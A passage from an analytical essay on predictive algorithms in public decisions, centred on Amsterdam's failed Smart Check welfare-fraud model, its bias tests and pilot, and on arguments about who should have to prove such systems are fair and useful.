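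That measure can hide a difference in how often the model wrongly flags honest applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data warranted investigation, according to the labels. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would have satisfied the city's definition. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, it would have flagged 26% of the Dutch and 35% of the non-Dutch, and an honest applicant might reasonably care more about those rates.

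### From the first test to the pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators checked the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

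To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among the cases that had warranted investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city had not checked for that, and Lighthouse Reports found it later.

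Between June and August 2023, Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 applications in a pilot whose results would affect the applicants. Amsterdam had said in the Dutch government's public algorithm register that it would decide afterwards whether this way of working was better for residents. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

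Pulitzer Center's article says that a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model completely replaced the caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the finding that the model was no better than people relies on how caseworkers had performed earlier, with different applicants.

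### Why Smart Check failed

Part of the failure probably had a simple technical cause. More than half the past cases used for training had warranted investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 50% of the training cases and 7% of real applications deserved investigation, and that the two sets of people were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 would then correspond to a real probability of about 9%, and the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to flag only people with at least a 56% chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low and says the city could easily have raised it.

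The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and that the model wrongly flagged 12% of the men and 14.6% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, samples of this size would show a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in eight. A longer pilot could have settled the question, but it would also have led to more needless investigations.

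Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city could not rule out that the model discriminated, but he did not think this was a reason to abandon it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping the pilot meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, since nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically. Amsterdam had promised a report on that bias but postponed it several times.

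Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought no amount of testing could have saved the project. He had warned that reweighting by nationality might hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as migrant women in particular neighborhoods. More fundamentally, he doubted that the city should use data on past behavior to judge what its residents would do. He asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

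Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, thought that all the testing had distracted officials from political questions, such as when profiling is justified. She also wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could talk to residents. Anke van der Vliet of the welfare recipients' council said her group had always maintained that caseworkers discriminated too.

Berkers and Chen are right that dropping the model did not make the process fair, but the pilot gave the city little reason to keep this particular one. The model had led to more investigations, which could delay payments people needed, without finding problems at a noticeably higher rate. De Zwart's objection is broader, and a failed pilot can't prove it, because a model with a better threshold might have passed.

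Dutch researchers are still debating whether to use such models at all. Hilde Weerts called this a difficult question in the April 2026 Cursor article *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*. She said that it is almost impossible to rule out discrimination in advance, and that preventing fraud might be better than trying to detect it.

### Who should have to prove what

Amsterdam had to decide whether the model's developers should prove that it was good enough or its critics should prove that it was not. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) put the burden on developers. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and making decisions about those people based on the predictions. They argue that any such system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer explains how it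 avoids a recurring set of flaws.

There are seven flaws on their list:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions.
- The target variable may differ from what the organization cares about.
- The people a model scores may differ from those it learned from.
- Many social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Technical fixes can't remove unequal results between groups.
- A proper appeals process would use up much of the money that automation is supposed to save.
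- People may change their behavior to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other documents. They identified 57 uses of predictive optimization and examined eight closely, including predictions of pretrial risk, child maltreatment, school dropout and loan default. They found all seven flaws in all eight. They conclude that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their sellers promise. They also offer 27 questions that people can use to challenge a particular system.

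Finding every flaw in eight systems, chosen because their consequences were serious, does not show how much harm each flaw does. Judges also find social outcomes hard to predict. In the New York study, the model ranked defendants by risk better than judges did, although neither could predict very well who would miss court. This is a partial counterexample to the claim about accuracy.

But several of the flaws do apply to the New York model. It learned from arrests made before 2014, and in 2020 the state stopped allowing cash bail for most misdemeanors and nonviolent felonies, so a court using the model after that would have faced different decisions. Predicting who will miss court also doesn't tell a judge what to do about it. In field studies of people with summonses for minor offenses in New York, a clearer form and text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 13% to 21% without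 jailing anyone. These cases were less serious than those in the bail study, but the results show why a developer should have to compare jail with other ways of getting people to court.

The burden of proof that Wang and colleagues propose has a drawback. If a court rejects a model until its developer answers every objection, judges continue to decide without their own decisions facing the same test. If the New York estimates are even half right, those judges will jail many people who would have come to court. Agencies could reduce this problem by also testing their existing decisions, as Amsterdam did.

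Ben Green, who studies information and public policy at the University of Michigan, also wants to change how data scientists justify their models. The main premise of his *Algorithmic Realism* (2026) is that the ultimate test of an algorithm is its impact in practice. He contrasts this with "algorithmic formalism", the usual approach of judging models by mathematical properties such as accuracy or a fairness measure.

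Green's own projects led him to this view. He told Hendrix (2026), in *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, that he once helped build a model to show the city of Memphis which neglected properties needed investment. The web platform stopped working soon after his team left because the city didn't have the staff to maintain it. The city also lacked the money to repair or demolish the properties the model identified, and a more accurate model would not have solved either problem.

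*Pour un réalisme algorithmique* (Guillaud, 2026) describes a project in Boston where Green was supposed to help ambulances respond faster. The obvious project was an algorithm for distributing ambulances around the city, but the data showed that many calls came from people who needed social services more than emergency medical care, such as homeless people and drug users. These calls came mostly from a few neighborhoods and peaked in the late afternoon and early evening. Green and the emergency service proposed a dedicated team for these calls, which gave those people better care and freed ambulances for medical emergencies. The analysis was useful even though it did not produce a predictive model.

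The bail evidence supports Green's argument that accuracy is not enough. Kentucky's scores had less effect over time because judges went back to their old habits, and testing the scores' accuracy could not have detected this. Virginia's judges had reasons outside the model to ignore high scores for young people. Green also told Hendrix that a tool can meet the usual standards of accuracy and fairness but fail because its users misunderstand it or don't want the information.

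His test is harder to apply before anyone has used a model. The results also depend on who uses it. Given the same recommendations, most of the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied made worse decisions than the algorithm, and a few made better ones. A disappointing trial may therefore reflect the court as much as its software. Amsterdam reached a reasonable compromise by testing its model on old applications, without consequences for anyone, and then running a short pilot that it was prepared to stop.

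Even a field trial needs a definition of success. In Dane County, the algorithm would have required cash bail more often than the judge did, including for some people whom the judge wrongly released without it. Officials who thought such mistakes much worse than needless bail could have preferred the algorithm on the same evidence.
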